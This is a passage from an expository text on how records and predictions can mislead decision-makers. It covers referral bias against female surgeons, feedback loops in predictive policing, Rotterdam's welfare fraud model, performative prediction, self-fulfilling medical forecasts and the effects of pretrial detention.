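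The increase under a boss is consistent with the boss repeatedly giving agents work they had already done well. But opinions were already uneven under random assignment, so selective hiring can't be the only cause of the unevenness. The agents also had no group labels, so they formed opinions about individuals, such as "person 3 makes a good manager". The experiment doesn't show that they would have extended these opinions to everyone who resembled person 3.

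### Surgeons after a patient's death

People sometimes extend a judgement from one person to others like them. Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, studied how American physicians changed their referrals to a surgeon after a patient did unusually well or badly. The data covered 2008 to 2012, according to *After a patient death, referring physicians shun female surgeons* (Becker's Hospital Review). An outcome counted as bad if the patient died within a week of surgery, and as good if a patient from the riskiest 1% survived and didn't return to hospital within a month.

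Sarsons compared male and female surgeons with equal qualifications and similar records of surgical outcomes. After a patient died, referrals fell more sharply for women. *A New Kind of Gender Bias for Female Surgeons*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, reports that women lost 60% of their Medicare billings from the referring physician, compared with 30% for men. Mother Jones' *When Women Fail They Pay a Much Bigger Price Than Men* (2017) says that most physicians kept referring patients to male surgeons at about the same rate as before. The two accounts may differ because one measures billings and the other referrals, but both report that women lost much more.

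Sarsons found that men gained more referrals than women after a good outcome. This fits better with physicians expecting less of women from the start, and so taking a death as evidence of poor skill and a success as luck, than with physicians simply knowing less about female surgeons. If they had simply known less, they would have learned more from each woman's results, and good outcomes should also have helped women more than men.

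After a bad experience with one female surgeon, physicians also became less likely to refer patients to other female surgeons, Fierce Healthcare's *Women surgeons pay tougher consequences than male colleagues for bad health outcomes* reports. This is the most relevant finding for the track-record argument because it concerns a judgement about a group. It also helps to rule out other explanations for the fall in referrals. A surgeon who has lost a patient may choose to operate less for a while, or the physician may know something about the case that isn't in the data, but these could only explain fewer referrals to her, not to other women.

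The physicians' reaction could also make their opinion harder to correct. After a patient died, female surgeons received fewer referrals for difficult procedures and high-risk patients, according to AORN. Because Sarsons counted good outcomes only among high-risk patients, these surgeons had fewer chances to achieve one.

### Managers' first hires

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, used the administrative records of a large American retailer to study how managers' experiences with workers of different races affected whom they hired next. Both good and bad experiences influenced later hiring, and early bad experiences with Black workers led to particularly large and lasting falls in a manager's hiring of Black workers.

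Benson and Lepage (2022), in an earlier version of *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, also reported that experiences with Black workers affected later hiring more than experiences with white workers did. Unlike in the surgeons' case, this could be because managers were less sure what to expect from Black workers. A manager who has known many white employees and few Black ones will learn more from each new Black employee than from each new white one, whether the experience is good or bad.

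Bad experiences had longer-lasting effects than good ones, as the hot stove effect predicts. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) formally models this asymmetry in hiring and found support for the model's main predictions in an experimental labour market. In the model, prejudice is mistaken statistical discrimination, which can arise from bad luck alone.

To show that this happened at the retailer, the researchers have to separate bad luck from everything else that could make a manager's early Black hires do badly. They call the experiences idiosyncratic, meaning particular to each manager and not part of a general difference between groups. A store with difficult working conditions might lose its first Black employees and then receive fewer Black applicants, even if its manager's opinions never changed. A manager who was prejudiced from the start might also treat Black employees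 badly, lose them early and hire fewer afterwards, in which case the prejudice would have caused the bad early results.

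## When the record reflects where people looked

Someone who compares the records of two groups usually assumes that the same kind of behaviour had the same chance of being written down in each. Police records often don't meet this condition. An offence enters the files only if one person commits it and another notices and reports it, so

recorded rate = rate of conduct × chance that someone records it.

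Suppose 10% of the people in S and 10% of those in T break a rule each year, and inspectors catch 40% of the offenders in S but only 10% of those in T. If each group has 1,000 members, the files will list 40 offenders from S and 10 from T. Every entry is accurate, but people in S appear to break the rule four times as often as people in T.

The gap can grow if officials use the records to decide where to look next. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average crime rate. Extra patrols there record more crime, and the police respond to the higher figures by sending still more officers. Predictive policing, which uses statistical forecasts to decide where officers should go or whom they should watch, can automate this process.

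### Drug crime in Oakland

Testing whether police records are misleading requires a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac built one for drug use in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They combined a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents matching the city's demographics, with a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas.

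Lum and Isaac then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. It forecasts each square's crime rate for the next day using only past recorded crimes:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the square's baseline rate, and each crime at an earlier time tᵢ adds an amount that fades over time. The parameter θ sets the size of this addition, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The idea comes from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

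Each day, the squares with the highest forecasts become "hot spots" for extra patrols. During 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same across these groups.

The algorithm only reproduced a pattern that was already in the records, so this result doesn't involve a feedback loop. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted square and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The algorithm put an increasingly high probability on most crime being in the squares it had targeted. But the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop would work but doesn't measure how strong it is in practice. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study didn't involve any predictions that police had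 used.

Another possible weakness of the estimates is that people don't always use drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written by one of the study's authors, notes that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Dealing is less likely to happen near home, so the estimates are less reliable for the remaining incidents, but this seems unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

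### Drawing patrols from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the problem to one police officer and two areas, A and B. They represent the records as coloured balls in an urn:

1. The urn starts with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the area it represents.
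3. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B.
4. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that an officer who visits an area finds crime at the true rate.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to either area, but the police start with six records from A and four from B. The table follows one possible sequence and includes only visits that lead to a discovery, since the other nine in ten leave the records unchanged.

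| Discovery | Chance that it is in A | Where it happens | Records afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | A | 7, 4 |
| Second | 64% | A | 8, 4 |
| Third | 67% | B | 8, 5 |
| Fourth | 62% | A | 9, 5 |

A now has a 64% chance of the next patrol, although it has no more crime than B. Further patrols do not pull that chance back towards 50%. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by Renlund to show that A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

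With six and four balls, that distribution averages 60%, so on average the police keep their original imbalance. A ends up with more than half the patrols about three times in four, and more than three quarters of them about one time in six. If the police start with 600 and 400 records instead, A's final share will almost always be within about three percentage points of 60%. A longer history therefore makes the original imbalance more permanent. If the police had chosen the area by tossing a fair coin each day, they would have learned that the crime rates were equal.

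When the crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, even if the rates are as close as 10% in A and 11% in B. In proportion to its crime rate, B should get 52% of patrols. But if B has half the records, the chance that the next discovery comes from B is 52.4%, and if B has 90% of them, the chance is 90.8%. B's share of the records keeps rising because this chance is always slightly above its current share. The records eventually rank the two areas correctly but greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

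The areas' records can take a very long time to diverge. If A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%, B's records have to grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of B's records to A's to double. If each area started with 100 records, B would need about 200,000 to have twice as many as A. For two areas with nearly equal crime, the more practical danger is that the police never correct an old imbalance.

The process is much faster if crime rates differ more and the police disregard old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's data by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round. They compared the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, which had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. The first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days the police were sending the officer only there.

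### Discounting discoveries

Ensign and colleagues' correction discounts discoveries in places where the police were likely to be looking. After each discovery, the police draw a second ball and add the record only if the two balls have different colours. They therefore keep a discovery in A with probability equal to B's share of the balls, and vice versa.

Suppose the police visit area A on 90 days out of 100 and area B on the other ten, and find crime on 10% of visits to either area. On average, they will make nine discoveries in A and one in B. If they keep records of only 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B, they will keep an average of 0.9 from each area. If B's crime rate were 11%, they would keep an average of 0.99 from B, so the new records would match the true ratio of A's crime rate to B's, 10 to 11.

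This method discards more than 80% of the discoveries. The police could instead keep them all and divide the number in each area by the chance of a patrol there. Nine discoveries divided by 0.9 make ten, as does one discovery divided by 0.1. Statisticians use the same correction, called Horvitz–Thompson estimation, for surveys in which some people are more likely to be picked than others.

Ensign and colleagues also tested their filter on PredPol's algorithm, changing only its input data. In simulations that each covered a year, the forecasts were still noisy but now fluctuated around the correct ratio.

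The correction works only if every area has some chance of a patrol, because an area the police never visit has no discoveries to reweight. This is the problem of selective labels again. The correction also adjusts for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If officers search twice as many people per visit in A as in B, they may find twice as many offences even when people in both areas offend at the same rate, and the correction won't remove that difference.

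### Crimes that victims report

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that its software doesn't forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Police learn about most crime from victims and witnesses, who report around 80% of the crimes in police reports, while officers on the scene account for about 6%, according to figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Someone whose car has been stolen is likely to call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby.

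Reports from the public greatly weaken the loop in the urn model, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. B gets 100% when the police count only discoveries. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would get 73% of patrols instead of the correct 67%. To remove the remaining error, the police have to discount discoveries but not reports, so they need to know which records are which.

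These calculations assume that people in both areas are equally likely to report a crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines what happens when they aren't, using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Respondents said whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. The last column below is the victimization rate multiplied by the reporting rate.

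| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who told the police | Reporting victims per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6 |
| Usme | 9% | 33% | 3.0 |

Residents of Usaquén were twice as likely to be victims as those of Usme, yet Usme has the worse record per resident.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime with these rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes. On average, it predicted 20% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén but 126% in Kennedy, even though the simulation left out feedback from patrols. Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate brought the predicted number of hot spots close to the true number in many districts, but the model still often chose the wrong squares within a district.

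Differences in reporting can make a group's record look better or worse than it should. If members of a protected group rarely call the police, the files will understate crime against them, and they may get too little protection. But Akpinar and colleagues cite American research on assaults that found the highest reporting rate, 44%, among Black victims of Black offenders, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. The direction of the error therefore has to be measured rather than guessed from a group's race.

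Patrols may also prevent crime, so sending more officers could reduce an area's recorded crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, focused on offences whose reporting depends relatively little on police presence. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 24% in places with long-standing problems and by 34% in places with temporary ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so a feedback loop that depends on patrols producing arrests is unlikely to have started there.

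### The Los Angeles trial

The best available field evidence on race comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, marking where burglary, car theft or theft from cars was predicted. They were encouraged to patrol the boxes when they had time. A random draw determined whether the predictions came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

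The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were also about the same, but arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
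|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's greater accuracy, since its boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in Foothill.

The result is reassuring about these forecasts, but there were too few arrests in the boxes to rule out a moderate racial effect. In Southwest, 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes were Black, compared with 76% in the algorithm's. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower in the algorithm's boxes to 17 points higher. The study also compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have been biased themselves. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the arrests were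 biased in both conditions. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders carried out the research.

The trial provides little evidence about the loop that Lum and Isaac simulated. The algorithm used reports of property crime, so an extra drug arrest in a box would not have affected the next day's map. The police also switched between the two methods from day to day, whereas a loop takes time to build up. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of system they tested and warn that pessimism may be justified if forecasts rely on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

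*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to examine longer-term effects. It compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of recent crime. PredPol produced the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of police in five of eight scenarios. But under PredPol, the distribution of police between individual neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six under hot-spot policing based on the previous month's crime.

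When PredPol used only records of aggravated assault, its patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used records of all crimes, they shifted towards white ones in most scenarios. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, which they admit is untrue. They could therefore measure how the feedback loop distorted those records, but not how distorted the records already were.

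Predictive policing is still in use in 2026. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police began using it around 2018 without first evaluating its likely long-term effects, and that the city now uses more AI in law enforcement. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method for checking crime records by comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. Auditors can treat an unusual profile as a reason to investigate, but they can't tell from it how much crime is missing from the records.

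### How Rotterdam's investigations became labels

Fraud investigators, unlike police patrols, usually record the people they clear as well as those they catch. Investigating more members of a group therefore doesn't automatically raise its recorded rate of fraud. The rate can still be misleading if investigators had stronger grounds for suspecting the people they picked from one group, or searched some people's affairs more thoroughly.

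From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. The labels came about as follows:

1. The city chose people to investigate. It picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips or as part of "themed" investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.
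2. Each person investigated received the label "yes fraud" or "no fraud". "Yes" included unintentional breaches of the rules.
3. The city trained the model to distinguish the two labels using 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance.
4. The model ranked all recipients, and about 1,000 of those with the highest scores were investigated each year. Their results joined the training data, and the city retrained the model annually.

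About half the people in the training data had a "yes" label, compared with 21% of those the city had investigated at random. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important factor in the model, and younger people received higher risk scores.

Lighthouse Reports explains how the choice of whom to investigate could create a false difference between the sexes. Suppose tips uncover a problem in 50% of cases and themed investigations in 20%, for men and women alike. If 150 of 200 women were investigated because of tips and the other 50 in themed investigations, 42.5% of the women would get a "yes" label. If 50 of 200 men were investigated because of tips and the other 150 in themed investigations, only 27.5% of the men would. The model could then treat being a woman as a sign of fraud, although the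 difference came entirely from how the city had found its cases.

It isn't known whether this happened. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men with otherwise identical characteristics, and 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. But Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the journalists couldn't check whether these differences matched real differences in rule-breaking. In 2021, answering questions from the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government passed on the city's defence that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. The model Lighthouse Reports examined did use sex, along with about 20 variables related to language.

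The scores led to investigations in which investigators sometimes visited people's homes and reportedly counted their toothbrushes, and hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. It has since abandoned work on an improved version because it couldn't rule out discrimination, according to *reexamining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register.

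Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems but also trained its model on past investigations, as Lighthouse Reports describes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of people. The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training cases, which nearly removed this gap in tests. In a 2023 live pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Amsterdam shelved the model that November.

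## When the decision causes the predicted outcome

An employer's own decisions can cause a gap in results between two groups, even if it chooses people from both by the same standard, observes plenty of them and records their results accurately. Such a gap is not evidence that the groups themselves differ. Suppose that new recruits from S and T alike succeed 80% of the time if the employer trains them and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The employer's system forecasts an 80% success rate for T and 30% for S, and the employer trains only the people it expects to do well, so it trains the recruits from T and not those from S. A year later, 80% of the recruits from T have succeeded and 30% of those from S. Both forecasts were exactly right, but the whole 50-point gap comes from the employer's decision about whom to train.

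The employer could have made either forecast for S and acted on it in either way:

| Forecast for S | What the employer does | Recruits from S who succeed | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Doesn't train them | 30% | None |
| 80% | Trains them | 80% | None |
| 30% | Trains them anyway | 80% | 50 points too low |
| 80% | Doesn't train them | 30% | 50 points too high |

A forecast is calibrated if it matches the share of people who go on to succeed. The first two forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the employer can't use calibration to tell which policy is better. In the third row, the employer treats S well and its forecast looks badly wrong.

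Other measures of accuracy don't solve the problem. One common measure is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. This error is 0.21 in the first row and 0.16 in the second, which happens to favour training. But if training raised the success rate from 10% to 60%, the error would be 0.09 without training and 0.24 with it. The employer would get the better accuracy score by leaving people untrained, because outcomes are easier to predict when 90% of people fail.

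In this example, the employer's treatment affects people after it hires them. People may also invest less in their skills because they expect rejection, but that happens before they apply.

### Forecasts that retraining leaves unchanged

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical framework for predictions that change what they predict. In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed population. In this framework, the population depends on the model. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the population it helps to create:

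PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

In the second formula, the population stays fixed at D(θ*) while θ varies. A stable model is therefore the most accurate one for the outcomes that occur when people use it, and retraining on those outcomes gives the same model. The definition doesn't compare them with the outcomes people would have had under another model, so a stable model can be both accurate and harmful.

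Suppose the employer trains anyone whose forecast is above 50%. If the system starts with forecasts of 45% for S and 55% for T, the employer trains only T, and the success rates are 30% for S and 80% for T. After the system is retrained once, its forecasts match these rates, and further retraining doesn't change them. The initial difference of 10 points, which may have been a mistake, has become a permanent gap of 50 points.

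Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards everywhere) and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the population. The employer's cut-off violates the last condition, because raising a forecast from 49% to 51% raises the success rate from 30% to 80%.

Their own example has no cut-off. It concerns a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and it also works for two groups. Let X be 1 for members of T and −1 for members of S. The forecast is ½ + θX, and the true chance of success is

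½ + μX + εθX,

where μ reflects the original difference between the groups and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. Suppose μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3. Before anyone uses a model, 60% of T and 40% of S succeed.

| Model | Forecasts (T, S) | Success rates when in use (T, S) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 60%, 40% | 63%, 37% |
| Retrained once | 63%, 37% | 63.9%, 36.1% |
| Stable, θ = μ/(1 − ε) | 64.3%, 35.7% | 64.3%, 35.7% |
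| Lowest performative risk, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) | 75%, 25% | 67.5%, 32.5% |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but it widens the gap from 20 points to nearly 29. The model with the lowest performative risk harms S more. Its forecasts are 7.5 points too extreme, but they push people towards more predictable outcomes, which reduces the average squared error by more than the miscalibration adds. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, stable models are close to those with the lowest performative risk. But performative risk measures only prediction error, so a low value isn't evidence that people are better off.

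*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework can't define the effect of introducing a model, because it doesn't include the option of using none. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) considers whether models that shape outcomes are valuable even when their forecasts are computationally indistinguishable from the true results.

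### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

Hospitals face a version of the training problem when they use a patient's expected outcome to decide on treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a medical centre that offers radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to restrict it to those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The centre therefore stops treating these patients. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so they were the ones benefiting, and the centre now treats only patients who don't benefit.

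The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has no figures, so suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
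| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC improves because the two types of patient now have more different outcomes.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern when there are two types of patient. If a treatment never makes a good outcome less likely, and doctors who used to treat everyone or no one start treating only patients with the better forecast, the AUC will stay the same or rise. It doesn't matter how accurate the model was beforehand. The rise is a sign of harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, because the untreated patients must have got worse. If it used to treat no one, the rise is a sign of benefit, because the treated patients must have got better.

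A fall in the AUC can also be good news. Doctors often give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, high-risk patients will have fewer heart attacks and become harder to distinguish from other patients, so the model's AUC will fall. A hospital that abandoned the model for this reason would lose the benefit.

A calibration check would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy case, because the model originally forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it didn't change treatment, or changed it only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. But they also note that many experts recommend updating a model when its performance changes. Here, an update would lower the forecast to 20% and restore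 calibration, but the patients would remain untreated. The updated model would be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient data. In the simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. The proofs cover only a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike. Still, doctors do withhold treatment on the basis of forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. They also found that guidance from American and European medicines regulators on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, which can improve while patients' outcomes worsen.

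A fixed rule can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which might include people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival rate could fall further. If the technology later improved enough to help them, the hospital would be unlikely to find out, just as an employer that has stopped hiring from S is unlikely to find out how well people from S would do the job.

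When doctors withdraw treatment because of a forecast that the patient will die, the patient's death doesn't show whether the forecast was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that such deaths will seem to confirm that treatment was futile, and that AI could make the problem worse by learning from the results of its own decisions. But some of these patients would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to work out how many patients treatment would have saved.

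### Passing a fairness test by imprisoning people

The equal-opportunity test compares how qualified people in each group are treated. In practice, an auditor counts people as qualified if they had good outcomes. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, show how a decision-maker can pass this test by changing people's outcomes.

Their example is a court that uses predictions of reoffending to decide whether to send convicted people to prison. Some of these people, the "backlash" group, will reoffend only if they go to prison. If the system predicts that they will reoffend, the judge imprisons them, they later reoffend, and the auditor counts them as unqualified. If it predicts that they won't, they stay free, don't reoffend and count as qualified.

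Suppose S and T each have 100 convicted people. In each, 40 will not reoffend whatever happens, 20 will reoffend whatever happens, and 40 belong to the backlash group. The court imprisons the backlash group in S but not in T.

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Imprisoned | 60 | 20 |
| Later reoffend | 60 | 20 |
| Don't reoffend, so count as qualified | 40 | 80 |
| Qualified people who stayed free | 40 of 40 | 80 of 80 |

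Every prediction comes true, and every person who counts as qualified stays free, so the court satisfies equal opportunity perfectly. It has also imprisoned 40 people from S who would have committed no further crime if left free. Comparing imprisonment rates would reveal the difference in treatment, but the court could defend the difference by noting that people from S reoffended three times as often.

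Blandin and Kash propose defining qualification by what could have happened. Their condition is

P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, S) = P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, T).

W is how well a person fares under the decision, and τ is the lowest acceptable level of W. Γ is 1 if some available decision would have been acceptable to both the person and the decision-maker. Here, that means the person could have stayed free without reoffending, which is true of 80 people in each group. The court left all 80 free in T but only 40 in S, so its decisions fail the test.

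Nobody can observe what the same person would do both if imprisoned and if left free. All 60 people imprisoned from S reoffended, and an auditor can't tell the backlash group from the 20 who would have reoffended anyway. The court's defence therefore depends on how confinement affects people, which researchers have to estimate from groups.

### What detention before trial does

American judges often decide within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. Because judges try to detain those who pose the greater risk, comparing detained defendants with released ones would give a misleading picture of detention's effects. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by using courts' near-random assignment of cases to bail judges. Some judges detain more people than others,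 so two similar defendants can receive different decisions depending on which judge they are assigned. The method measures the effect of detention on "marginal" defendants, those about whom judges would disagree.

Detention made conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that being in jail weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations. Detention also reduced crime before trial and missed court dates, but it had no detectable net effect on future crime.

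This result is evidence against the idea that detaining people because they are predicted to reoffend usually causes them to reoffend. Some people could still react as Blandin and Kash's backlash group does if detention makes others less likely to offend and the two effects cancel out. The result applies only to pretrial detention of marginal defendants, not to prison sentences or to everyone in jail. The question remains open because other research in Philadelphia has found that requiring money bail increases reoffending.

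The effects on work are clearer. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) summarises the earlier study's estimates, which imply that detention made people nearly 10 percentage points less likely to have a formal job. A person detained for three days would lose an average of $29,000 over their working life. Dobbie and Yang warn that these estimates are noisy. But if they are roughly right, an employer or lender that later finds that former detainees are in a weak financial position is partly seeing the effects of detention.

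Convictions matter even more for the track-record argument, because officials use them in later decisions. A bail judge, for example, normally reviews a defendant's criminal history. If someone pleads guilty because they are in jail, the conviction may count against them after their next arrest, even though they behaved no differently from someone who waited at home and was acquitted. *Distortion of Justice*, which used a similar method in Philadelphia, found that detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.2 percentage points, compared with an average conviction rate of 49%.

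Dobbie and Yang report that Black and Hispanic felony defendants in the United States are substantially more likely to be detained than white defendants with similar charges and characteristics. The difference varies greatly by county. Harris County in Texas was 34% more likely to detain Black defendants than comparable white ones, while Baltimore County in Maryland was 1% less likely. Groups whose conduct is identical can therefore have different conviction rates, and the size of the difference depends on the local courts.

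### Cashiers and their managers

An employer can affect workers' performance even without a formal decision such as withholding training. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied this in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. The main sample was 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts. The researchers classified the 28% with North African or sub-Saharan African names as minority workers, because French law doesn't allow researchers to ask about ethnicity.

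The new cashiers worked with different managers on different days and had no say in their schedules, which a computer program set to meet expected demand. Glover and colleagues could therefore compare the same cashier's performance under different managers. They found no sign that minority cashiers worked with the more biased managers at busier or less convenient times.

An Implicit Association Test measured the managers' bias. Managers sorted French names, North African names, and words such as "reliable" and "incompetent" to the left or right of a screen as fast as they could. A manager who was quicker when North African names shared a side with the negative words received a higher bias score. By the usual thresholds, 66% of managers showed moderate to severe bias and 9% showed little or none.

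Biased managers might be bad at managing everyone, so Glover and colleagues compared how much minority cashiers' performance changed under a more biased manager with how much other cashiers' performance changed. The table gives the effect of a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts missed | 1.6% | 1 percentage point more |
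| Time at work, compared with schedule | About as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds more |

Most of these effects are small, but they mattered to the cashiers' prospects. The stores posted scanning speeds in the break room every week, could dismiss people for repeated absences, and offered only 30% to 40% of new cashiers a longer contract. Because the chain paid by the hour, the bias also reduced minority cashiers' earnings by an estimated 2.5%. The true effects may be larger, because a person's score on the bias test varies from one occasion to the next. Glover and colleagues estimate that this variation could reduce the measured effects by a factor of about 1.8.

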